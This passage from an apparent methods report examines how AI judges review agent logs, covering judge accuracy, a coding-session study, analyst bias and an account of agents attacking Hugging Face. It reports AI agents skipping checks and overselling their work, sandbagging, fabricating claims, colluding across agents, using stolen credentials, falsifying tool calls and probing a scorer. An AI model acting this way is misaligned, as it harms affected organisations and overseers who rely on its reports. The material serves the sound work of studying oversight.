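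Before discussion, pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of the runs. The best judge matched the settled labels about as often, so this benchmark can hardly show further improvement. Wang and colleagues also found that a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successful and on failed runs, strongly predicted how well it ranked agents, while its precision did not. Studies that measure only precision, by checking whether their judge's flags are right, as Kapoor and colleagues did for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, therefore don't show how far their comparisons can be trusted.

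*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks in desktop programs, with a median of 121 steps. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of similar instructions, and the team swapped the instructions within each pair. This produced competent recordings that do not quite do what the instruction asks. In one, the instruction requires a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon and does everything else correctly. The table shows results on the 528 hardest items, which the team selected because three other models often got them wrong.

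| Judge | How it read the run | Valid runs accepted | Invalid runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Searching with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Searching with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Searching with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

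Letting the judge search the recording helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Qwen 3.6, so an analyst can't assume that tools improve a judge. Judges with similar balanced accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 with tools and Qwen without them are only about three points apart on that measure, but Qwen misses 38.5% of the invalid runs. GPT-5.5 misses only 10%, but it also rejects 28% of the valid runs. If a tenth of all runs were invalid, only about a quarter of GPT-5.5's rejections would be correct.

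The recordings show people at work, so they lack agents' reasoning text and typical mistakes. Results were also much better on the easier items, where GPT-5.5 with tools scored 92.6%.

Judges do far worse when they have to locate the errors in a run. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight models could find 841 errors that four experts had marked in 148 agent logs. Its strictest measure counts an error as found only if the model identifies both its category and its location. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on this measure, with 18.3% on web research logs and 5.0% on software repair logs. The software logs averaged about 600,000 tokens in their raw format, and three of the eight models could not process them.

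Those models date from early 2025, but newer ones also do poorly at locating errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, runs of up to 200 steps and asked them to find the first mistake. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs. Two people who marked the first mistake independently agreed on the step with a kappa of 0.73, so ambiguity can explain only part of the models' errors. The models were better at deciding whether a run had failed, but each either flagged too many good runs or missed too many failures.

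Models seem able to learn to locate errors. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the human labels, and it located first mistakes better than the six larger models did, including in scientific work that its training had not covered.

The main limitation of these tests for reviewing the log of a week-long run is that they use much shorter logs. Rahman and colleagues' runs stop at 200 steps, and the judges in *AgentHorizon* received at most 300 screenshots when they read a recording all at once. Analysts have to estimate error rates for logs with thousands of steps from their own labelled sample.

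### Why judges miss cases

Length is the best-documented cause of missed errors. In *TRAIL*, the accuracy of models in locating errors fell as logs got longer, with a correlation of −0.38. Longer logs may also come from harder tasks, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that length lowers accuracy. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it varied the length of constructed runs from 2 to 64 turns. Two of seven judges were nearly perfect on short runs and barely better than chance on long ones, and their scores on short runs didn't predict the drop. The average over all seven declined smoothly, a pattern that no individual judge followed. An analyst therefore has to test the particular judge on logs of the length it will review.

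Some behaviour is hard to detect because it consists of several events, none of which is suspicious alone, as in the borrowed-key examples. Nearly all the models in *TRAIL* scored zero on the hardest category, losing track of earlier context or instructions. Omissions are also hard to detect, because a judge has to check the whole log to confirm, for example, that an agent skipped a required test.

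Judges also tend to accept failed runs that look successful. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the model, there were 78 such runs, and 71 of them were failures that the methods had accepted. In 27 cases the methods overlooked a condition in the task, such as that a car park had to be the *nearest* one, and in another 27 they accepted a partial result. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, and 30 of them were successes that the methods had rejected, most often because they relied on the last screenshot when the evidence was in an earlier one. Two raters independently sorted 30 of these cases by cause and agreed on 29.

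Sometimes the evidence isn't in the log, or the judge doesn't receive it. In one part of *The Oversight Gap*, the log contained nothing that distinguished good runs from bad ones, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of 50% at every length. A better model or prompt could not have helped. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a judge that receives an agent's code, execution logs and data files as well as its final report, because some failures can't be detected from the report alone. The judge must also support each finding with a line number, file name or exact value.

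The agent's reasoning is most useful to reviewers when its actions look innocent. When METR hid the reasoning from its judges, they detected less sandbagging, since an agent that fails on purpose can produce the same output as one that can't do the task. Hiding the reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows in the code, but this result is less certain because METR had only a few reward-hacking runs with visible reasoning. METR also expects that analysts will be able to detect some sandbagging only by comparing results across many tasks.

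Finally, judges can share errors with one another and with the agent. In Wang and colleagues' test of five methods, at least four were wrong together on 78 runs with Qwen and 48 with GPT-5-mini. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about four and three runs. Some runs are hard for both models, since 22 appeared on both lists when chance would produce about four. But most of the shared errors were specific to one model. Running the same model with five different prompts therefore gives much less protection against errors than five independent judges would.

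A judge model that resembles the agent may miss the agent's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures the similarity of two models by how much their mistakes overlap, and finds that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Having people review a sample of the unflagged segments is the best protection, because a second model may miss the same problems.

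### Applying the method to 8,600 coding sessions

Many of these problems come up in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which Transluce published in August 2026. The study covers about 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work, some from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. The team looked for "overselling", where the agent describes its work as more complete or better tested than the log supports, and "monitor evasion", where it weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission.

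The team wrote a rubric for each behaviour with the help of a language model, tried it on 100 random sessions and revised it after reading the cases that the judge model had flagged as severe. A case was severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into use. Claude Opus 5 was the judge for the final rubric. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best case that each severe flag was mistaken and then decided whether to overturn it. People reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

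| Sessions | Behaviour | Number judged | Any case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce | Overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The study's conclusion gives the rates of 1.9% and 1.8% for all 8,600 sessions, but they apply only to SWE-chat. Across both collections, each rate is about 1.1%.

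The study is good evidence that severe cases occur in real use. The team read sessions closely, described several in detail and published the data, so others can check them. The accuracy of the rates is less clear, because the team reports neither precision nor recall. The second model checked only the cases flagged as severe, so it could remove false alarms but couldn't find missed cases. It did not check the milder cases, which make up most of the totals of 14.7% and 34.7%.

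The estimated rate of severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat depends heavily on the judge's recall and false-positive rate, which are missing. Under the Rogan-Gladen formula, the true rate would be 3.0% if recall was 60% and the false-positive rate 0.1%, but 1.1% if recall was 80% and the false-positive rate 1%. The rubric makes the higher estimate more plausible, because the judge must have strong evidence to call a case severe and must treat anything unknown as not severe. The team also mentions that the judge had difficulty with omissions, and that it was often impossible to tell how much a skipped test mattered without the full code.

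Automated review may also miss cases because the judge makes the same errors as the agent. Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent in 79% of the SWE-chat sessions judged for monitor evasion, and the judge, Opus 5, was a later model from the same developer. Using an OpenAI model to challenge the flags reduces the risk that shared errors lead to false alarms, but it doesn't help with cases that Opus 5 never flagged.

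The rate also depends heavily on whose sessions are in the collection. One user accounts for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because this user's projects had explicit rules about code review that an agent could break. That is between 43% and 54% of the severe cases, because the published chart of cases per user adds up to 76, but 1.9% of 4,990 sessions is about 95. Treating the sessions as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 2.3% for the severe rate. Resampling whole users instead would leave this user out of more than a third of the samples and make the interval much wider.

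A session without any review or test requirement can't contain monitor evasion, so the rate among sessions where it was possible must be higher than 1.9%. Dividing the number of cases by the number of sessions that had such a requirement would be more informative. The study also warns against comparing models, because people used them for different tasks. Some of the groups are also small. The overselling rate of 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from 37 sessions, and the 17% for Claude Opus 4.7 comes from 46.

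The judge's labels would be a convenient starting point for measuring recall. In SWE-chat, the judge labelled about 95 sessions as severe monitor evasion, 640 as milder cases and 4,255 as having none. Severe cases that it misjudged are most likely to be among the 640, so reading 150 of those would give a useful estimate of how often it underrated a case. If reviewers read another 150 from the 4,255 and found no severe cases, that group could still contain up to about 85, almost as many as the judge found.

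## How the analyst's choices shape the findings

An error rate is measured for one judge applying one rubric to one kind of segment. An analyst who changes any of these may reach a different conclusion from the same log, even if every choice is reasonable. Pilditch and colleagues list the judge, the rubric, the unit of analysis and the later statistics among these choices. They call the problem a "garden of forking paths", a phrase that the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken popularized. It can arise even when the analyst runs only one analysis, if they settle each choice after reading the log, because the option that fits the expected result then tends to look more sensible.

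### Twenty-four analyses of one log

Suppose an agent works for a week and sends its user 200 progress reports, 100 in each half of the run. The analyst wants to know whether the reports became more misleading over time, and can use any of three suitable judges. The judge can code each report separately or each phase of work as a whole, with 20 phases in each half of the run. A report can count as misleading under one rubric if a tool result contradicts it, or under another if it leaves the user with a false impression. Unclear cases can count as "no" or as "yes". These choices allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 analyses.

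The invented results below show how much the share of misleading segments changed from the first half to the second, in percentage points.

| Judge and segment | Contradicted, unclear = no | Contradicted, unclear = yes | False impression, unclear = no | False impression, unclear = yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, reports | +1 | +4 | +3 | +9 |
| Judge B, reports | −2 | +3 | 0 | +6 |
| Judge C, reports | −1 | +5 | +2 | +11 |
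| Judge A, phases | −5 | +5 | 0 | +10 |
| Judge B, phases | −10 | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Judge C, phases | −5 | +5 | +5 | +15 |

One analyst could report that misleading phases became 15 points more common, and another that they became 10 points less common. Both would be describing their own analysis accurately, and a reader of only one report would have no reason to suspect the other result.

Reporting all 24 analyses gives a weaker but more useful answer. The share rose in 15 analyses, fell in six and stayed the same in three, with a median change of +3 points. The table also shows that the choice of how to count unclear cases matters most. When they count as misleading, 11 of 12 analyses show a rise, compared with 4 of 12 when they don't. The analyst now knows to read the unclear cases from the second half closely.

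A rise in 15 of 24 analyses doesn't mean that a rise is 63% likely, because all 24 use the same log and share any mistake common to the three judges. The spread across analyses also leaves out the chance variation that a second run would reveal. An analyst can make a result look robust by adding near-copies of a favourable analysis, so it is best to list the defensible options before seeing any results.

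Human analysts differ in this way too. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues published an experiment in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

### How a story gets into the labels

Some of the analyst's choices bias the results, such as using a rubric that describes only the behaviour the analyst expects. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study in which agents played chess against a strong program. The study's definition of hacking included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the agent might be trying to confuse its opponent, so an ordinary bad move could count as cheating. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of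 games, but object to treating a poor move as a hack.

A rubric should include ordinary explanations as possible answers. For a false report, the rubric might list that a tool returned wrong information, that compaction removed the correct information, or that the log doesn't show why the report was false. The analyst can also measure how much the rubric's wording affects the judge's answers. Suppose a judge reviews 100 false closing messages. It answers yes for 60 when asked whether each was meant to mislead, and yes for 70 when asked in a separate pass whether each was an honest mistake. At least 30 messages got a yes both times, so their label depends on which explanation the rubric mentioned.

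Summaries can add motives and causes that the log doesn't contain. In the backup run from the earlier sections, an agent used a colleague's key after forty failed retries and blamed a brief connection problem. A model might summarise this as "Frustrated by repeated failures, the agent stole a colleague's key to meet its deadline, then covered its tracks."

| Phrase in the summary | Evidence in the log |
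|---|---|
| "Frustrated" | Forty retries and a guess that the fault was temporary |
| "Stole" | The agent took the key from a shared folder; nothing shows whether it was allowed to |
| "To meet its deadline" | No deadline |
| "Covered its tracks" | The closing message gives the wrong cause and omits the key; no reasoning explains why |

The summary is easy to believe because the events it describes happened and only the links between them are invented. The error carries over into any later step that works from summaries. For example, a judge that searches the summaries for cover-ups will find one here.

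A story can also enter when a reviewer accepts a model's draft. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These numbers won't carry over to agent logs, but log reviewers have another reason to rely on the draft, since checking it may mean reading thousands of steps. The two reviewers in *Failure as a Process* worked from the same draft, so it could have influenced them too.

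A draft also affects where a reviewer looks. If it cites turns 3 to 42 as the important part of the backup run, a reviewer may confirm the retries and never reach the borrowed key in turn 44. Asking reviewers to approve or reject each statement in the draft won't reveal what the draft left out.

### Codes for deceiving and panicking

An analyst who uses codes such as "deceives" or "panics" is interpreting behaviour as well as recording it. Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI compare the use of such words in research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were impressed when a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that trainers had unknowingly prompted many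 of them, and that Nim often kept signing until he got what he wanted.

According to Summerfield and colleagues, studies of scheming often rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, don't define what would count as evidence, and describe results in terms of the models' beliefs and desires. In one experiment, researchers instructed models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. The researchers took this as a warning that models could hide their abilities, but one would also expect it from models that follow instructions.

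For Summerfield and colleagues, deception requires more than a false statement. The agent must mislead someone while privately holding an accurate representation of the facts. They consider an agent's written reasoning suggestive evidence of this, but not proof, because the text may reflect only part of the process that produced the answer. In experiments they cite, models often changed their answer after receiving a hint, but their reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30% of cases. (A later passage in the paper gives this as the share that failed to mention it.)

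*The Secret Agenda* (2025) defines deception more broadly, as observable behaviour that could mislead, without assuming anything about beliefs. *AI deception* requires a strategic element, which excludes accidental falsehoods, and notes that philosophers still dispute whether models can genuinely deceive. An analyst can defend either definition, but it is a mistake to count cases under the broad one and then draw conclusions that need the strict one, such as that the agent will adapt if someone starts checking its reports.

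Splitting the code by the evidence it needs makes this mistake easier to avoid.

| Code | Evidence needed | Backup run |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The message and the facts | Yes |
| Statement contradicts the agent's own evidence | Correct information in the model's input when it wrote the message | Yes, the expired key appeared two turns earlier |
| Stated intent to mislead, then the act | Reasoning that proposes misleading someone, followed by a matching message | No such reasoning |
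| Tendency to deceive | Repeated cases under varied conditions, with controls | One run can't show this |

Analysts have good reason to use "stated intent to mislead" when the log supports it. If the agent's reasoning contains a plan to report an invented result and its next message reports that result, calling the message only a false statement leaves out the plan. The plan matters because giving the agent better information would fix an honest error but not a deliberate one. The order matters too, because reasoning written before the message can't be an excuse made up afterwards.

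Summerfield and colleagues would object that a model can play many roles, much as an actor can play a gangster without being one. This is a strong objection to inferring a lasting character from one run, but a weaker objection to recording what the agent planned and did in that run, because the user received false information whatever role the model was playing.

"Panicking" is harder to defend because it is less clear what evidence would distinguish panic from text that resembles it. The AI Village is a project that gives agents their own computers, a shared chat and open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as having spent two weeks there convinced it was trapped. It had been misclicking, and it published a plea for help. Coders could label this "blames the software for its own misclick", "expresses distress" and "abandons the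 task". These codes keep what a reviewer needs to fix the problem and leave open whether the model felt anything.

### The AI Village's search for deception

Findings about lying in the AI Village depend heavily on whether the search requires stated intent. Tekofsky first examined the subject in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, after the project had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each. The team had noticed many convenient falsehoods but no case where an agent stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lied.

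Claude models tried to send about 300 emails promoting their projects, most of which contained errors or made-up claims. A charity declined to use one of their tools, but later emails claimed that it had approved or even adopted the tool. Claude Opus 4.1's memory held both the rejection and another agent's claim that the charity had validated the tool. Tekofsky avoids calling the emails lies and suggests "doublethink" as the most obvious explanation. But doublethink, like lying, implies a mental state, and the memory shows only that the model's input contained two conflicting notes.

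The team later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for intentional deception. It found 64 cases where an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did it, such as reporting made-up web addresses or actions it had never taken. This systematic search found cases that casual viewing had not, whereas systematic counting in the ape studies made an impressive finding disappear. Some of the cases may be new, though, since the project had run 19 models by then.

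The 64 cases amount to about one per 1,700 summaries, but this isn't the rate at which the agents deceived people. The count omits the many false emails that came without any stated intent, and an agent may produce hundreds of summaries without reporting anything to anyone. Tekofsky doesn't describe how the team conducted the review, how many cases it might have missed, or whether a second reader agreed with the labels. Because the team worked from summaries, a phrase such as "decides to make up a link" could come from the model that summarised the reasoning. The cases are useful as examples to check against the full logs. Tekofsky presents the project's events as proof that certain behaviour can happen, and warns against treating them as controlled measurements.

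### What the Hugging Face attackers were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked, rather than to get the answers to the test.

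Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation together. The report that Redwood Research published on 26 August is their joint report, not a separate assessment. OpenAI published its own report that day, drawing partly on the joint team's work. The team had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI had set the dates to investigate, agreed the questions with the team and supplied the logs, so the two reports would share any gap in that material.

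The joint team had about 1,300 logs, most of them millions of tokens long, with the agents' full reasoning. It also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The team spent six days at OpenAI and roughly $400,000 on model calls. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. People inspected a small number of passages and checked what they could.

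The selection of logs affected the team's interpretation. OpenAI first provided about 285 logs, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team initially thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a phase of a collective project, and learned that it was an agent's name only after receiving a much fuller set of logs. To check how complete this set was, the team traced 100 random messages back to their authors. It estimated that the agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

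To study motives, the team had GPT-5.6 Sol tag the logs of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The model tagged 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' logs, so at least 86 had both tags. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or logs for about 30. If 16 of the 60 belonged in the other group, solutions or logs would be the more common main motive. The team says the two motives were often hard to separate and that it didn't have time to inspect the labels in detail.

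Other evidence supports the agents' interest in the scorer better than these labels do. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. Their reasoning shows that they kept working because they expected the scorer to read their logs and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags. Some agents also ran experiments on the scorer that put their own tasks at risk. From the actions alone, an analyst would struggle to explain why agents that had the answer continued. Together, the reasoning and actions are strong evidence that the agents wanted information about the scorer, but they don't show precisely how this interest compared with their interest in solutions.

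The choice of reader also affects the findings. The team found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose log it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol's first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. In a second analysis, the model suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The team found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but could not rule it out.

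The definition of a behaviour also changed the results. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own logs. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. About 7% of the logs contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, so the recorded command wasn't always the one that ran. The cases found were small, obvious tests, but the team acknowledges it might have missed subtler ones.

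The report has less evidence for its account of the agents' ethical reasoning. The team ran automated checks on 10 to 30 logs to learn whether agents knew that the attack was outside their task. It quotes several agents that recognised this and saw none that considered the attack an intended part of the test. If that observation is based on 30 random logs, up to about 10% of the agents could still have considered the attack intended. With ten logs, the limit is 26%.

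Researchers could test the main explanation more directly by giving some agents a full description of the scorer and seeing whether fewer of them joined a similar attack in a sealed environment. The team could not run the internal model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had shut it off. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to examine what agents would do under different circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour.

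### Safeguards against a biased reading

Blind coding means hiding information that could influence the coder, such as the agent's developer, the expected result, other coders' labels and any model draft. It takes little effort, but coders can often work out the hidden information from the log, for example when an agent mentions its own name. They may also need some of it. CAISI's judges, for example, needed the score to recognise cheating. One solution is to have coders record one label before seeing the score and another after, and to report how many labels changed.

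An analyst can develop the codebook on some runs, freeze it, and apply it once to runs that nobody used to develop it. With 200 runs, that might mean developing it on 120 and holding back 80. This prevents the analyst from adjusting definitions until the expected pattern appears, but it doesn't correct a definition that was biased from the start. If the analyst revises the codebook after seeing the 80 runs, the next test needs new ones. An analyst studying a single incident may have no comparable runs to hold back. Later parts of the same run are a poor substitute because they depend on what happened earlier.

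To search for contrary cases, an analyst first writes down what would count against the explanation. In the Hugging Face incident, the 100 agents with tagged motives had all joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined quickly, which leaves up to about 50 that didn't. If those agents were just as interested in the scorer, that interest can't explain who joined. METR quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out. The search works only if the data include contrary cases and the judge can recognise them, so people should read some of the logs themselves.

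Summerfield and colleagues propose a related test for experiments, in which the scenario keeps its structure but loses its menacing content. An agent that receives conflicting instructions about shutting itself down may waver between them. If it wavers just as much when the conflicting instructions are about which of two desserts to recommend, the experiment shows how it handles conflicting instructions and provides little evidence that it resists shutdown.

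Transect's test of replacing label names with neutral codes is also useful for loaded words such as "deceives", but the result should be compared with how many labels change when the judge repeats the task with the original names. If renaming changes 12% of the labels, the name has little effect when a repeat changes 10%, but a large effect when a repeat changes only 1%. The test can't detect bias in the definition itself, since a judge will easily recognise deception from a description of it.

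A second team can expose choices that the first team didn't notice making, but only if it chooses its own logs, rubric and judge. Two teams that use the same model on the same selected logs will probably make some of the same errors, and so can people with similar expectations. Summerfield and colleagues note that a small, close-knit group produced most of the papers on scheming, and recommend "adversarial collaborations", in which researchers who disagree design a test together. Such checks take time, and few organisations can give two teams access to confidential logs.

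An audit trail helps others check the work. It should include the original logs, the rule for selecting them, every version of the rubric, each judge's answers, and any labels that people or models changed. It should also include the analyses that the analyst tried and dropped, so readers can see how many gave different results. Even with a full audit trail, running the judges again may produce different labels, as Pilditch and colleagues point out.

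Confidentiality can restrict what analysts are able to quote and verify. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others. They also could not confirm some details because they no longer had access to the logs while writing.
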